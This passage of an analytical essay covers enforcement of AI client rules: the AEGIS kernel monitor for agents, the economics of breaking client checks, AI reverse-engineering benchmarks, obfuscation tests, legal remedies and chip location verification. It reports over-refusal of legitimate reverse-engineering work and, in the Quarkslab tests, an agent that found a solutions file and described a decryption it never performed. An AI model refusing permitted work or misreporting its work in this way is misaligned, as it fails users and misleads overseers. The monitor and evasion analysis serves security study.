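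*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the agent's actions instead. Its system, AEGIS, is for shared research computing clusters, where an agent normally has all its user's permissions. Before the agent starts, AEGIS receives a profile of what the task requires, including which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. A monitor in each machine's kernel then records the files the agent opens, the connections it makes and the programs it starts.

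Every second, the monitor signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also checks activity across agents, because if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, the two may be passing data that neither could safely send out alone. AEGIS slows the job after a minor violation. For more serious violations, it withdraws access to files, suspends the job, or ends it and cancels its credentials.

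In tests on real hardware, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers had built, in each of three trials, typically after half a second. By then the agents had sent out at most a few hundred bytes. A separate study of 42 legitimate actions produced no false alarms, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% by the usual rule of thumb.

The attacks are also a limited test because Li and colleagues designed them together with the defence. When they removed any one of four specialised checks, the matching attack went undetected, and a version with only rules about file locations caught none of the attacks. An attack that nobody anticipated might therefore succeed. The researchers acknowledge that the system treats anything the profile allows as legitimate, so it protects only as well as the profile describes the task.

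AEGIS relies on a trustworthy kernel and on an operator who controls the cluster. An AI developer could meet those conditions for agents it hosts, as could an employer on its own servers. A subscriber's laptop does not meet them, because the owner controls its kernel.

### The three kinds of check compared

For each kind of rule, the table compares checks in client software, attestation by hardware on the user's machine, and checks on the developer's servers.

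| Rule | Software checks | Hardware attestation | Server checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and plan limits | Deter most users until someone publishes an imitation of the approved client | Can identify a registered app on some platforms, but not a program that drives it | Count tokens and enforce caps reliably, but cannot be sure which client used a plan login |
| Who may use the model | Can collect a location or device details, which the owner can falsify | Can tie a login to one device, but does not identify the person | Use payment, identity documents and vetting, but miss some false accounts and stolen credentials |
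| What the model is used for | Can add a rule to the prompt, which another client can leave out | Gives almost no help, since a genuine client can send a forbidden request | Screen every prompt and answer from any client, but struggle with ambiguous requests and divided projects |
| Safety features in the harness | Can run the features, but the user can turn many off or change clients | Would have to cover the harness, its settings and its tools, which ordinary laptops cannot shield | Reveal little about a local harness, but nearly everything about a fully hosted one |

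## What it costs to break or imitate a client

Software checks deter most subscribers only until someone publishes a working imitation of the approved client. Whether anyone does depends largely on how much the work costs and how much the result is worth to the people who use it. A simple model compares the two. An unapproved client pays off for its users as a group when

n·v·T > F + n·m

Here n is the number of users, v is the client's monthly value to each user, and T is the number of months before the developer changes the check. F is the one-off cost of breaking or imitating the check, and m is what each user must pay again after every change or ban.

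### A worked example

Suppose a client has 1,000 users, and each saves $800 a month by running it on a $200 plan instead of paying about $1,000 for the same tokens through the API. If the developer changes the check every two weeks, T is 0.5, and the users together save 1,000 × $800 × 0.5 = $400,000 before the client stops working. If m is close to zero, any F below $400,000 is worth paying, and $400,000 is enough to hire several specialists for two weeks.

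If each user instead has to spend $500 after every change but saves only $400 in two weeks, each one loses $100, and adding users increases the total loss. The inequality can be written as n·(v·T − m) > F, so sharing F among more people helps only if v·T is greater than m.

The table applies the model to five cases over one two-week period. The $20,000 figure for F and the value to the laboratory are both invented.

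| Who uses the client | Value per user per month | m | Total saved | Total cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subscribers | $800 | $0 | $400,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| 1,000 subscribers | $800 | $500 | $400,000 | $520,000 | No |
| 100,000 subscribers | $800 | $500 | $40 million | $50.02 million | No |
| One subscriber alone | $800 | $0 | $400 | $20,000 | No |
| One laboratory copying the model's answers | $2 million | $500 | $1 million | $20,500 | Yes |

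A repeated cost per user therefore deters many ordinary users, but it is negligible for one well-funded actor, which only compares F with a very large v. The exception is an actor that needs many accounts, because it pays m for each one. At $500 each, replacing all of the roughly 24,000 false accounts that Anthropic reported in February would cost $12 million, which might make even a laboratory hesitate.

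For an open-source client that updates itself, m is little more than the wait for a fix. It is higher when people have to buy something again, as customers of cheat sellers do at roughly $10 to $240 a month. The risk of a ban also raises m, by $500 if a user has a 10% chance in each period of losing an account worth $5,000 to them. A Google account that holds years of email could easily be worth $5,000. But an honest customer who is banned by mistake loses just as much.

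The m needed to deter people also depends on how often the check changes. If it changes every two weeks, any m above $400 is enough. If the developer leaves it unchanged for a year, v·T rises to $9,600, and a $500 charge no longer deters anyone.

### How much an unapproved client is really worth

The $800 figure is probably too high for most people. It fits someone whose only alternative is the API, but a subscriber who could do the same work in Claude Code on the same plan gains only the convenience of a preferred interface, which might be worth $50 a month. A thousand such users would gain $25,000 in two weeks, which is barely more than the invented F. An m of $25 would cancel the entire gain.

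This makes v the easiest part of the inequality for a developer to change. Google lowered it in December by letting outside programs launch its harness, and OpenAI lowered it by letting subscribers sign in from OpenCode and Pi. Neither company had to make a check harder to break. But v remains high for people who want to run an agent around the clock on a flat rate, because permission to use another interface doesn't reduce it unless the plan also allows that much use.

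The model also assumes that users pool their money. In practice, someone has to do the work before anyone benefits. Open-source maintainers often do it unpaid, and cheat sellers recover the cost through subscriptions. Both have to advertise the result, so a popular client attracts the developer's attention and T shrinks as n grows. Publishing a client also gives the developer's lawyers someone to contact, as happened with OpenCode. Someone who could afford F alone would avoid both problems because they wouldn't need to advertise.

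### AI's progress at reverse engineering

Most of F is the time of people who can reverse engineer a program, or work out how it functions from its shipped form. Few people have this skill, and apparently only two were cracking new Denuvo games between 2020 and 2025. AI has changed this so quickly that results from early 2026 are already out of date.

*CREBench* (Chen, Wang et al., April 2026) tested eight models on 432 small programs, each with a cryptographic key hidden inside. This task resembles extracting a secret from an attesting client. The model had to identify the cipher, recover the key, reproduce the program's behaviour and find an input the program would accept. Counting the best of three attempts, GPT-5.4 scored highest, with an average of 64 points out of 100, and found the accepted input for 59% of the programs.

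Three human experts, given up to two hours per program, averaged 92 points. They attempted only the 48 hardest programs, while the model's average included the easier ones, so their lead was probably larger than 28 points. But Chen and colleagues stopped each AI attempt after 30 rounds of interaction, and a paying attacker could have let the model continue.

*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, SRE-Bench, in the summer. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 private programs, which average about 17,000 lines and which no model could have seen in training. The researchers compiled the programs in different ways and added protections to many of the copies, producing 262 versions, each with six automatically graded tasks.

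GPT-5.6 Sol initially had the best result. It completed an average of 61.4% of the tasks per version, and all six tasks on 31.5% of the versions it was graded on. DAPLab, the Columbia University group that hosts the project's page, described the benchmark as far from solved.

That description was out of date by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model fully solved 88.0% of the versions in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7% under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1% and 98.1%, according to Spence and colleagues.

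The jump from 31.5% to 99.2% exaggerates the progress because the test conditions changed along with the model. The companies ran the later tests with their cybersecurity safeguards off, no spending limit and several attempts, a setup ordinary customers cannot buy. In the public version of the test, Astra fully solved 82% of the versions that produced a gradable result. The fairest comparison is between the two single-attempt scores, 55.9% and 88.0%, which is still a large gain for one generation of models.

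The 99.2% figure is also limited because the private grader picked out the correct answer among the four attempts. On 69 of the 262 versions, Astra produced both right and wrong answers, which someone using it for real work would have to tell apart. This is easier for someone imitating an AI client, because the developer's server accepts the request when an attempt is right. A developer could make this signal less useful by accepting suspicious requests and acting against the account days later, as game publishers sometimes do with cheaters.

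### What this does to the cost of imitation

One part of SRE-Bench is unusually close to client imitation. The AI receives a client program that uses a private, encrypted protocol, along with fragments of recorded traffic, and has to write a program that can communicate with a live server. The server uses a new key each time, so replaying an old session does not work. With safeguards off, each of the five models tested solved all 64 versions of this task within four attempts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall score was much lower.

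Spence and colleagues report that in the public test, each version cost an average of $13.50 and took 18 minutes with Astra, compared with $42.50 and 88 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol. But individual attempts published on Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the benchmark's leaderboard, cost from about $7 to more than $130, and many of the most expensive ones failed.

In the worked example, a lone subscriber saves $400 in two weeks. Imitating a real client's check would be worthwhile for that person even if it cost about 30 times as much as an average SRE-Bench version. Someone with a v of $50 would save $25 and could afford less than twice the average. AI therefore makes imitation affordable for individuals, but mainly for heavy users. Riot has already seen the equivalent in games, where AI coding agents have produced many cheats, each used by only one person.

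Private imitations would weaken the developer's best responses, because an unpublished imitation leaves no project to send a legal request to and no common traffic pattern to look for. The developer could still limit the account's total usage, and a subscriber working alone has to adapt to every change the developer makes without help.

AI also affects T. If a developer changes its check once a month and imitators need three weeks to catch up, their client works for about a week each month. That week is worth roughly $200 to each user, so an m of $500 deters them. If catching up takes a day, the client works for almost the whole month and is worth nearly $800, so the same m no longer deters them.

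Some parts of m do not fall when analysis gets cheaper. AI can repair a client after an update, but it cannot restore a banned account or replace a blocked piece of hardware. It also doesn't make identity checks easier to pass, at least for people unwilling to use false documents. A developer that raises these costs should still deter attackers as models improve, though its honest customers must meet the same requirements.

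### How far the tests apply to a real harness

A harness can be much larger than a benchmark program. The Claude Code source that leaked in March had more than 512,000 lines, about 30 times the SRE-Bench average. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not cover software of that size.

A large program is harder for a model to analyze because the model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) measured 4,000 real programs against a limit of one million tokens. Even after a tool had translated the programs into fairly readable code, between 1.9% and 39.1% were too large, depending on the group of programs. Size may protect Claude Code less than it seems, because an imitator who has found the part that computes the attestation value has to understand only that part.

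The same researchers compared nine AI models with human analysts who had earlier written up the same two small programs, and scored everyone on the same seven points of understanding. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human analysts on both programs and were much faster. The other six models were less consistent. The test covered just two programs, and neither the humans nor the models could run them, so the result suggests only that the strongest models had caught up with human analysts on small problems.

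The human results come from *Decompiling the Synergy*, by Basque, Doria and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on both programs, with AI help on one. That help raised the novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, to the experts' level. Experts gained almost nothing, and the AI sometimes misled them with invented findings, especially about security flaws.

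The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025 with models that are now old, so the finding that experts benefit only a little may be out of date. The benefit to novices has a more lasting effect on F. An AI developer could once assume that only a few specialists were able to study its client closely. AI tools let more moderately skilled people do so, which makes it more likely that somebody will have both the ability and the motive.

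Public code lowers F further. Spence and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same compression task with three programs. The first had about 1,100 lines of new code, and the model solved every version for an average of $0.90. The second was a well-known public program with about 200 changed lines, and it cost $2.19. The third was a full-size private program, which cost $31.45, and the model failed on one of its eight versions. By that measure, a large program built mostly from public code is about as easy to solve as a tiny private one. Much of Claude Code is now effectively public, and Codex CLI always was, so only the parts that remain secret can add much to the cost.

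### Obfuscation against AI agents

Developers can respond by making their clients harder to analyse. SRE-Bench tested this with 44 protections that its researchers wrote, some of them modelled on commercial products. The effect depended largely on the model. Protection cut Claude Fable 5.1's average from 5.33 tasks out of six to 0.32, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50. Astra's average fell by only 0.10, but each task it completed cost about 1.5 times as much on protected programs.

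Half of the protected versions needed a licence server, which sent a key or part of the program's logic each time the program ran. An AI developer might favour this design, since its client is always online. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the server-based designs were only slightly stronger than the protections that kept everything in the file. Astra averaged at least 5.56 tasks out of six on every server-based design. Spence and colleagues assume an analyst who fully controls the machine, as a subscriber does, and say that no local protection can keep that analyst from eventually seeing what the processor runs. They aim only to make the analysis take more effort.

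For *The Cost of Understanding*, an April 2026 study, Elastic Security Labs hid a password in a small program and built 22 versions of it, all but one protected by an academic obfuscator. It then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recover the password without running the program. Two tests broke down. The model solved eight of the other 20, including the unprotected one. Successes cost a little over $2 each on average, and failures a little under $5. The model solved none of the programs with the heaviest combinations of protections.

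Elastic then strengthened the settings on programs the model had already solved. The model still solved them, but one cost 4.5 times as much as before. For a company that analyses thousands of malicious programs a day, that increase can make the work unaffordable. Someone imitating an AI client has only one program to analyse, and 4.5 times a couple of dollars is still less than a subscriber saves in a day.

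Quarkslab, a security company that designs such protections, spent a couple of weeks on similar tests with Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. The AI agent had 80 minutes to recover hidden text from small protected programs, and had averaged about 45 minutes in early tests. The agent found ways around every protection, though Quarkslab never saw it undo one.

The agent often misreported how it had reached an answer. In one test it found a file with the solutions and then described a decryption it had never performed. It sounded equally confident whether its conclusions were right or invented. Quarkslab concluded that obfuscation still multiplies an attacker's costs, and it suggested protections that return a believable wrong answer instead of failing visibly. Such protections are more useful for hiding text than for protecting a client check, because the server eventually has to accept or refuse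 the request.

Attempts to dissuade the agents failed. Spence and colleagues put notices in their protected programs asking AI agents not to reverse engineer them. The more capable agents dismissed the notices immediately, and in one configuration the notices helped an agent find the protected code. Elastic's hidden instructions had no effect on Opus 4.6 either.

### Defenders can use AI too

Elastic's study also gives developers their strongest counterargument. In a one-week project, its researchers used Opus 4.6 to write new protections, tested each one against another copy of the model, and then revised it. In one case the model solved the first version in under 12 minutes for $2.56, but it spent about 46 minutes and $8.83 on the revised version and returned a wrong answer.

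An AI developer could estimate F in advance by doing the same with its strongest models before each release of its harness. It could also use a substantially different check in each release, so that imitators could reuse little of their earlier work.

But the evidence for this reply is limited. Elastic capped spending at about $10 per program and did not let the model run the programs. It expects its advantage to shrink as agents gain that ability. The researchers also thought a skilled person under the same restriction would defeat one of their designs, which relied on a decoy, in less than five minutes. A protection that stops today's model may not stop the next one, as the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra shows.

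When many people share a client, changing the check often is not enough to make F matter again. With 1,000 users, a v of $800 and an F of $1,000, the check would have to change more than once an hour before breaking it cost more than it was worth. Paying customers could not update that often. More frequent changes help mainly by interrupting people's work, which raises m. If the check changes every week and each interruption wastes $50 of a user's time, a person who values the client at $50 a month will soon give up. Someone with a v of $800 still comes out about $135 a week ahead and will continue.

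### Refusals and the move to open-weight models

AI developers also supply many of the tools that people would use to study their clients, so they can raise F by having their models refuse to help. Their restrictions on reverse engineering appear to come from concern about cyberattacks rather than a wish to protect their own software, but they also affect attempts to study that software.

The restrictions became controversial in the autumn of 2026. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made it easy to use an AI agent on a device, and people used it to remove advertising from televisions and revive abandoned gadgets. According to VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which draws on reporting by 404 Media, Claude Code then began refusing to decompile programs (turn them back into readable code), and some Codex users received warnings or lost their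 OpenAI accounts for "cyber abuse".

One user said that a ban had cost about $500 and that the account had been used only to analyse devices locally. Another reported a warning after asking Codex to review the security of their own code. On 26 October, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it blocked or whether it will restore them.

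Anthropic accepted some mistakes of this kind. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) explains that the company temporarily chose a wider margin of safety against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce false alarms. OpenAI also warned at Astra's launch that its safety checks could interrupt legitimate work.

These refusals make the best models harder to use. In the public SRE-Bench test, Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 versions, mostly because of refusals. It fully solved 57% of all 262, compared with 99.2% without safeguards, and produced no gradable result on the games. But the benchmark's tasks do not involve attacking anyone, so the same refusals also stop legitimate research.

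Some researchers have already turned to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. Matt Brown, a security researcher, told 404 Media that he was buying hardware to run them because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". He had recently used the open-weight GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank.

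Open-weight models are weaker at this work, though not on every task. GLM 5.2, the version before Brown's, completed an average of 0.21 of the six tasks on SRE-Bench and none on protected programs. But Kimi K3, also open-weight, was one of the three models that matched the best human analysts in the October study. Running a large model locally requires an expensive computer and some skill, which would deter a subscriber who wants to save a few hundred dollars. A company that resells access could spread the computer's cost over thousands of customers.

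## Which rules technical enforcement can carry

As AI makes client checks cheaper to break, more of them will fail, but a check that sometimes fails can still be good enough for the rule it protects. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every check on a client lets some users through.
2. Rules differ in how much failure they can bear.
3. The same check can therefore be sufficient for one rule and inadequate for another.

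The first premise is based on past cases rather than a proof, and a few protections, such as the Xbox One's, have held for years. But an AI developer has to work with whatever laptop the customer owns, so it should expect failures without knowing in advance how often they will happen.

The second premise is easier to see with a formula. Suppose N people would like to break a rule, a share e of them gets past the check, and each does harm h. Then

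expected harm = N·e·h

If B is the most harm the developer can accept, the check is good enough when e is below B/(N·h). The developer can accept many failures when h is small but almost none when h is very large. The formula treats all evaders as alike, which is a mistake for some rules.

### Prices, logs and weapons

The first example is plan pricing, with invented numbers. A million subscribers pay $200 a month, and 3% of them use a disguised client to run $1,000 worth of tokens each at API prices. Their unpaid usage is 30,000 × $800, or $24 million, which is 12% of the plan's revenue. Evasion by 3% of users can therefore cost much more than 3% of revenue, because the people who bother to evade are mostly heavy users. The $24 million is an overestimate, since API prices presumably exceed the cost of running the model and some of these people would have used as many tokens in Claude Code.

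More important, the plan's usage caps limit how much the developer can lose on each account, and the developer can tighten the caps or raise the price the next month. A check that only discourages most people can therefore be enough to enforce a pricing rule.

Logs are different because criminals are more likely than other users to remove them. Suppose a developer uses the harness's logs to find criminals, and 1,000 of its million users are criminals. If 2% of ordinary users and half of the criminals move to a client without logs, the logs still cover about 98% of all users but only 50% of the criminals. The overall figure would therefore make the system seem much more complete than it is for its intended purpose.

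Permission prompts can protect the user or protect other people. Users generally want a prompt that stops an agent from deleting their own files, and those who switch it off mostly bear the consequences themselves, so partial coverage is fine. Partial coverage is less adequate for a prompt meant to stop an agent from attacking somebody else's server, because the people who remove it may include those who intend the attack. Anthropic lets users bypass prompts in the genuine Claude Code, which suggests that it regards them mainly as protection for the user.

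Help with a biological weapon leaves the least room. Suppose that 20 people seek such help while a model is on sale, and a safeguard stops each of them 95% of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A check that blocks 99% of attempts would be very good for enforcing pricing rules, but it still leaves about an 18% chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets an answer. The chance of an attack is lower, because a person who gets an answer still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. However, the calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, which would no longer be true if someone published a workaround that everyone could use.

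Client checks contribute very little here, and enforcement depends on server-side screening, vetted access and the model's training. The same arithmetic applies to those safeguards.

### What a partial barrier is still worth

An imperfect check can still be valuable if it makes evasion more costly, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) argue in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They are writing about smuggled hardware, but the argument also applies here. In the weapon example, improving the safeguard from 95% to 99% cuts the chance of at least one success from 64% to 18%.

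This does not mean the developer can rely on the check. A barrier may be well worth building and still be a poor reason to release a model that would be dangerous without it.

A barrier can also delay misuse, and how much this helps depends on what people do with the time. An AI developer might use a few extra weeks to fix a known fault. If the danger is a weapon, a delay helps only if defences improve in the meantime.

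The third benefit is that checks help expose deliberate evasion. Someone who disguises a client must do so on purpose or install a program that does it. Some of the people Google suspended in February had not known they were breaking its terms, but someone who writes a spoofing client could hardly claim that. A check also lets investigators concentrate on the small share of traffic that fails it, although that share will include some honest customers and miss the best imitators.

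Passing results can also mislead the developer. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider a much wider range of information about each country. Logs from genuine harnesses have the same defect as those inspections, since they describe only the users who chose to run one.

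Developers can combine several barriers, but the gain is probably smaller than multiplying their pass rates suggests. If, for example, a client check let 5% of attackers through, a server check let 10% through, and the two outcomes were unrelated, only 0.5% would pass both. The outcomes are probably related, because a person skilled enough to pass one check is more likely to pass the other. In that case, the true figure lies between 0.5% and 5%.

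### What the law adds

A developer can use the law against some of the people a check misses, if it can identify them. The simplest legal tool is a contract. Anthropic's commercial terms, which VentureBeat quotes, forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". Anthropic can close the account of a customer who does so, or sue. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a lawsuit requires an identifiable defendant, as Denuvo's lawsuit has shown.

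Ordinary copyright law may help against some clients. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Anthropic Did Not Make a Mistake in Cutting Off Third-party Clients* says that many outside tools copied Claude Code's entire system prompt and changed some tool names. The author, who is not a lawyer, thinks the prompt is obviously Anthropic's intellectual property. A client with its own prompt would avoid this complaint.

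Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law that Denuvo used, goes further. It prohibits getting past a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. It separately prohibits making or distributing tools for the purpose. Three US appeals court decisions come close to the situation of an unapproved AI client:

- In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer maker used an authentication exchange to shut out rivals' toner cartridges, and Static Control sold chips that imitated the genuine ones. The court lifted an order against Static Control, partly because anyone who bought the printer could read its program anyway, so the exchange did not control access to it.
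- In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), volunteers had worked out how Blizzard's games identified themselves to its servers and built a substitute server. They lost. The court enforced the contract term against reverse engineering, and it rejected their interoperability defence because the substitute also accepted pirated copies.
- In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a company sold a program that played World of Warcraft for its users and avoided Blizzard's monitor. The court held that breaking the game's rule against bots was not copyright infringement. Selling the tool nevertheless violated section 1201, because the monitor controlled access to the live game world.

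The World of Warcraft case looks the most useful to an AI developer because it concerns a check on the user's machine and a service on the company's servers. But people made the game's art and sound, whereas a subscriber with a disguised client receives the model's answers, and the US Copyright Office does not regard material that a machine generated without human authorship as protected. The subscriber never receives the model, and already has a lawful copy of the harness, much like the owner of a Lexmark printer. The developer would therefore need to persuade a court that its check controls access to copyrighted software running on its own servers. US appeals courts also disagree about whether section 1201 requires any connection to infringement.

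One exception to Section 1201 covers interoperability. A lawful user of a program may get past its protection to learn what an independently written program needs to exchange information with it, if that information is not already available. The developer of an outside harness might invoke this exception but would face two obstacles. The *Davidson* ruling let a contract take the right away, and learning how to communicate with a server does not entitle anyone to use it at a subscriber's price.

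Every three years the Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions, which have covered good-faith security research for about a decade. They cover getting past a lock but not distributing tools for doing so. In 2024 the Copyright Office advised against an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201.

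European law gives users a firmer right to examine software. Article 6 of the EU's Software Directive (2009) allows a lawful user to decompile a program where this is indispensable for making an independently created program work with it, and Article 8 voids contract terms that forbid this. The user may examine only the necessary parts, and may not use the findings to write a substantially similar program. A European subscriber could therefore probably study how Claude Code communicates, whatever its terms say. The directive does not oblige Anthropic to answer requests from the resulting program, and it is unclear whether a secret used for attestation counts as interface information. Article 7 requires remedies against people who distribute tools meant solely to bypass a program's protection.

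None of these rules has had a clear test against an AI client. OpenCode complied with Anthropic's legal request, so no judge had to rule on the request's legal basis.

### Objections to client restrictions

David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, wrote that January's block seemed "very customer hostile". *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* quotes a later post in which he called it "a paranoid attempt to force devs into Claude Code". It also quotes George Hotz, a programmer whom Sony sued in 2011 over his work on the PlayStation 3's protection, who warned Anthropic that "you will convert people to other model providers". OpenCode and Pi became popular with OpenAI's subscribers, which fits his prediction, but their share of Codex traffic does not show how many of those people had left Claude.

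Garry Tan, an investor who runs Y Combinator, argues in *Anthropic's War on Its Own Power Users* that the real purpose of the blocks is lock-in. If customers could use their plans with any harness, they could leave Claude whenever a rival's model did better on a test. Tan compares the blocks with the music industry's lawsuits against file sharers, which failed, while Spotify later succeeded by selling them something convenient. He would let power users pay a higher flat fee and use any client.

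The lock-in argument is plausible, but the evidence for motive is thin, since Tan relies largely on an anonymous comment. Anthropic sells API access to users of every client, including its rivals' clients, which counts against a lock-in motive. But a heavy user pays around five times as much through the API, so the discount favours Anthropic's own harness. Load and lock-in could both be reasons for the rule. Tan's higher tier also assumes that some flat price would cover an agent that runs continuously, and he does not say what that price would be.

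The competition complaint covers more than the harness. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic bought Stainless, whose software generates toolkits that OpenAI, Google and Cloudflare used, and said it would wind down the hosted products. Tan likens the restrictions to the conduct for which the US Justice Department sued Apple. The comparison is strained, because a programmer can change AI provider in an afternoon, while an iPhone owner has to replace the phone. A company that has built its automated tests around one provider will take longer to switch, and City AM's *Claude was the nice guy of AI* recommends keeping a substitute ready.

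Developers have a reasonable case too. They pay for every token, and nothing obliges them to offer the same discount for every use. VentureBeat quotes Artem K, a programmer known as banteg, who called the block "the gentlest it could've been", since Anthropic could have deleted accounts or billed people retroactively at API prices. 12 Grams of Carbon adds that the prompt the outside tools copied sent users to Claude Code's issue tracker, so Anthropic received bug reports about software it had not written. The same source has more sympathy for users, most of whom probably did not know that their tool broke the terms.

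That sympathy supports the critics' complaint about notice, which is probably their strongest. According to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, the block stopped automated workflows overnight, and Anthropic did not publish its explicit wording until about six weeks later. A month's warning would have done Anthropic little harm.

Security researchers object for a different reason. A client that sends data from people's machines needs outside scrutiny, and under a ban on reverse engineering, that scrutiny depends on accidents or on researchers willing to risk their accounts. The public learned of Claude Code's attestation routine only because Anthropic made a packaging mistake. OpenAI avoids much of this problem by publishing the source of Codex CLI.

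Privacy and control of one's own machine matter more as checks reach deeper into it. One service that demands attestation does little harm, but if banks, games and AI developers all refused machines without an approved operating system, people who build their own would lose access to many everyday services. This concern is behind GrapheneOS's campaign for fairer checks. The objection is strongest against intrusive checks that protect prices, since usage limits on the server already prevent most of the harm those checks are meant to stop.

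### Location checks in AI chips

Another proposal that depends on devices in other people's hands, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming US law. It would require exported chips to carry some means of verifying that nobody has diverted them. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025.

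Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December.

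According to the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections. Within the same year it would have to make a rule requiring reports whenever a mechanism cannot confirm a chip's status or there is evidence of tampering. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, stresses that nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a "kill switch" or a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area. The required mechanisms would only alert the authorities to possible problems, whereas a client check usually refuses service.

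One candidate mechanism works by timing. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a key built into it. The reply cannot travel faster than the physical limit, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. An owner can make a chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear closer, provided the server's operator calculates distance from the physical limit and not from typical network speeds. Avellar and Grunewald estimate the cost at under $1 million for the chips' firmware and $2.5 million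 to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

The weak point is again a secret held by the owner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that an extracted key would let other chips pass as the registered one. It considers sealing the chip in an enclosure that would make the chip destroy itself if tampered with. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a key. They report up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

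Even so, technical enforcement is more likely to work for advanced AI chips than for a coding client. A chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and can't be copied like a program. A few companies buy most of them and install them in large buildings that can be located. Someone who extracts a chip's key can fake only that chip's identity and must repeat the physical work for the next one, whereas a published client serves any number of users. In the cost model, the repeated cost m therefore stays high.

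Governments can also physically inspect chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest recalling randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. If a buyer of 10,000 chips had secretly resold 500, a recall of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one missing chip. Data centres already remove chips for repair, so the burden should be modest, although embassies would need storage and trained staff. AI developers could not check their subscribers' laptops this way.

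Inspections can fail too. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged scheme in which dummy servers with copied labels stood in for machines already shipped to China, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, sensibly objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler might have time to move things.

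Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, compared the options by simulating more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks in any scenario. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that inspections would still be useful for following up leads. He said that complete prevention is impossible and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra costs would deter. The aim is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings.

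Export controls on chips can tolerate some failures, because a few hundred smuggled chips would change little about what China can train, while several hundred thousand might matter. A location check can therefore miss some smuggled chips and still serve its purpose, whereas a safeguard against catastrophic answers fails if it misses even one.

Confirming a chip's location does not establish how the chip is used, just as confirming that a harness is genuine does not establish how the harness is used. Chinese companies can rent chips that never leave a permitted country. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the Commerce Department issued rules on such remote access in November, requiring export licences for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

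The objections resemble those to client checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. Foreign distrust is a more serious concern. Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Beijing summoned Nvidia to discuss location tracking. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the fear that wary buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips were still far behind.

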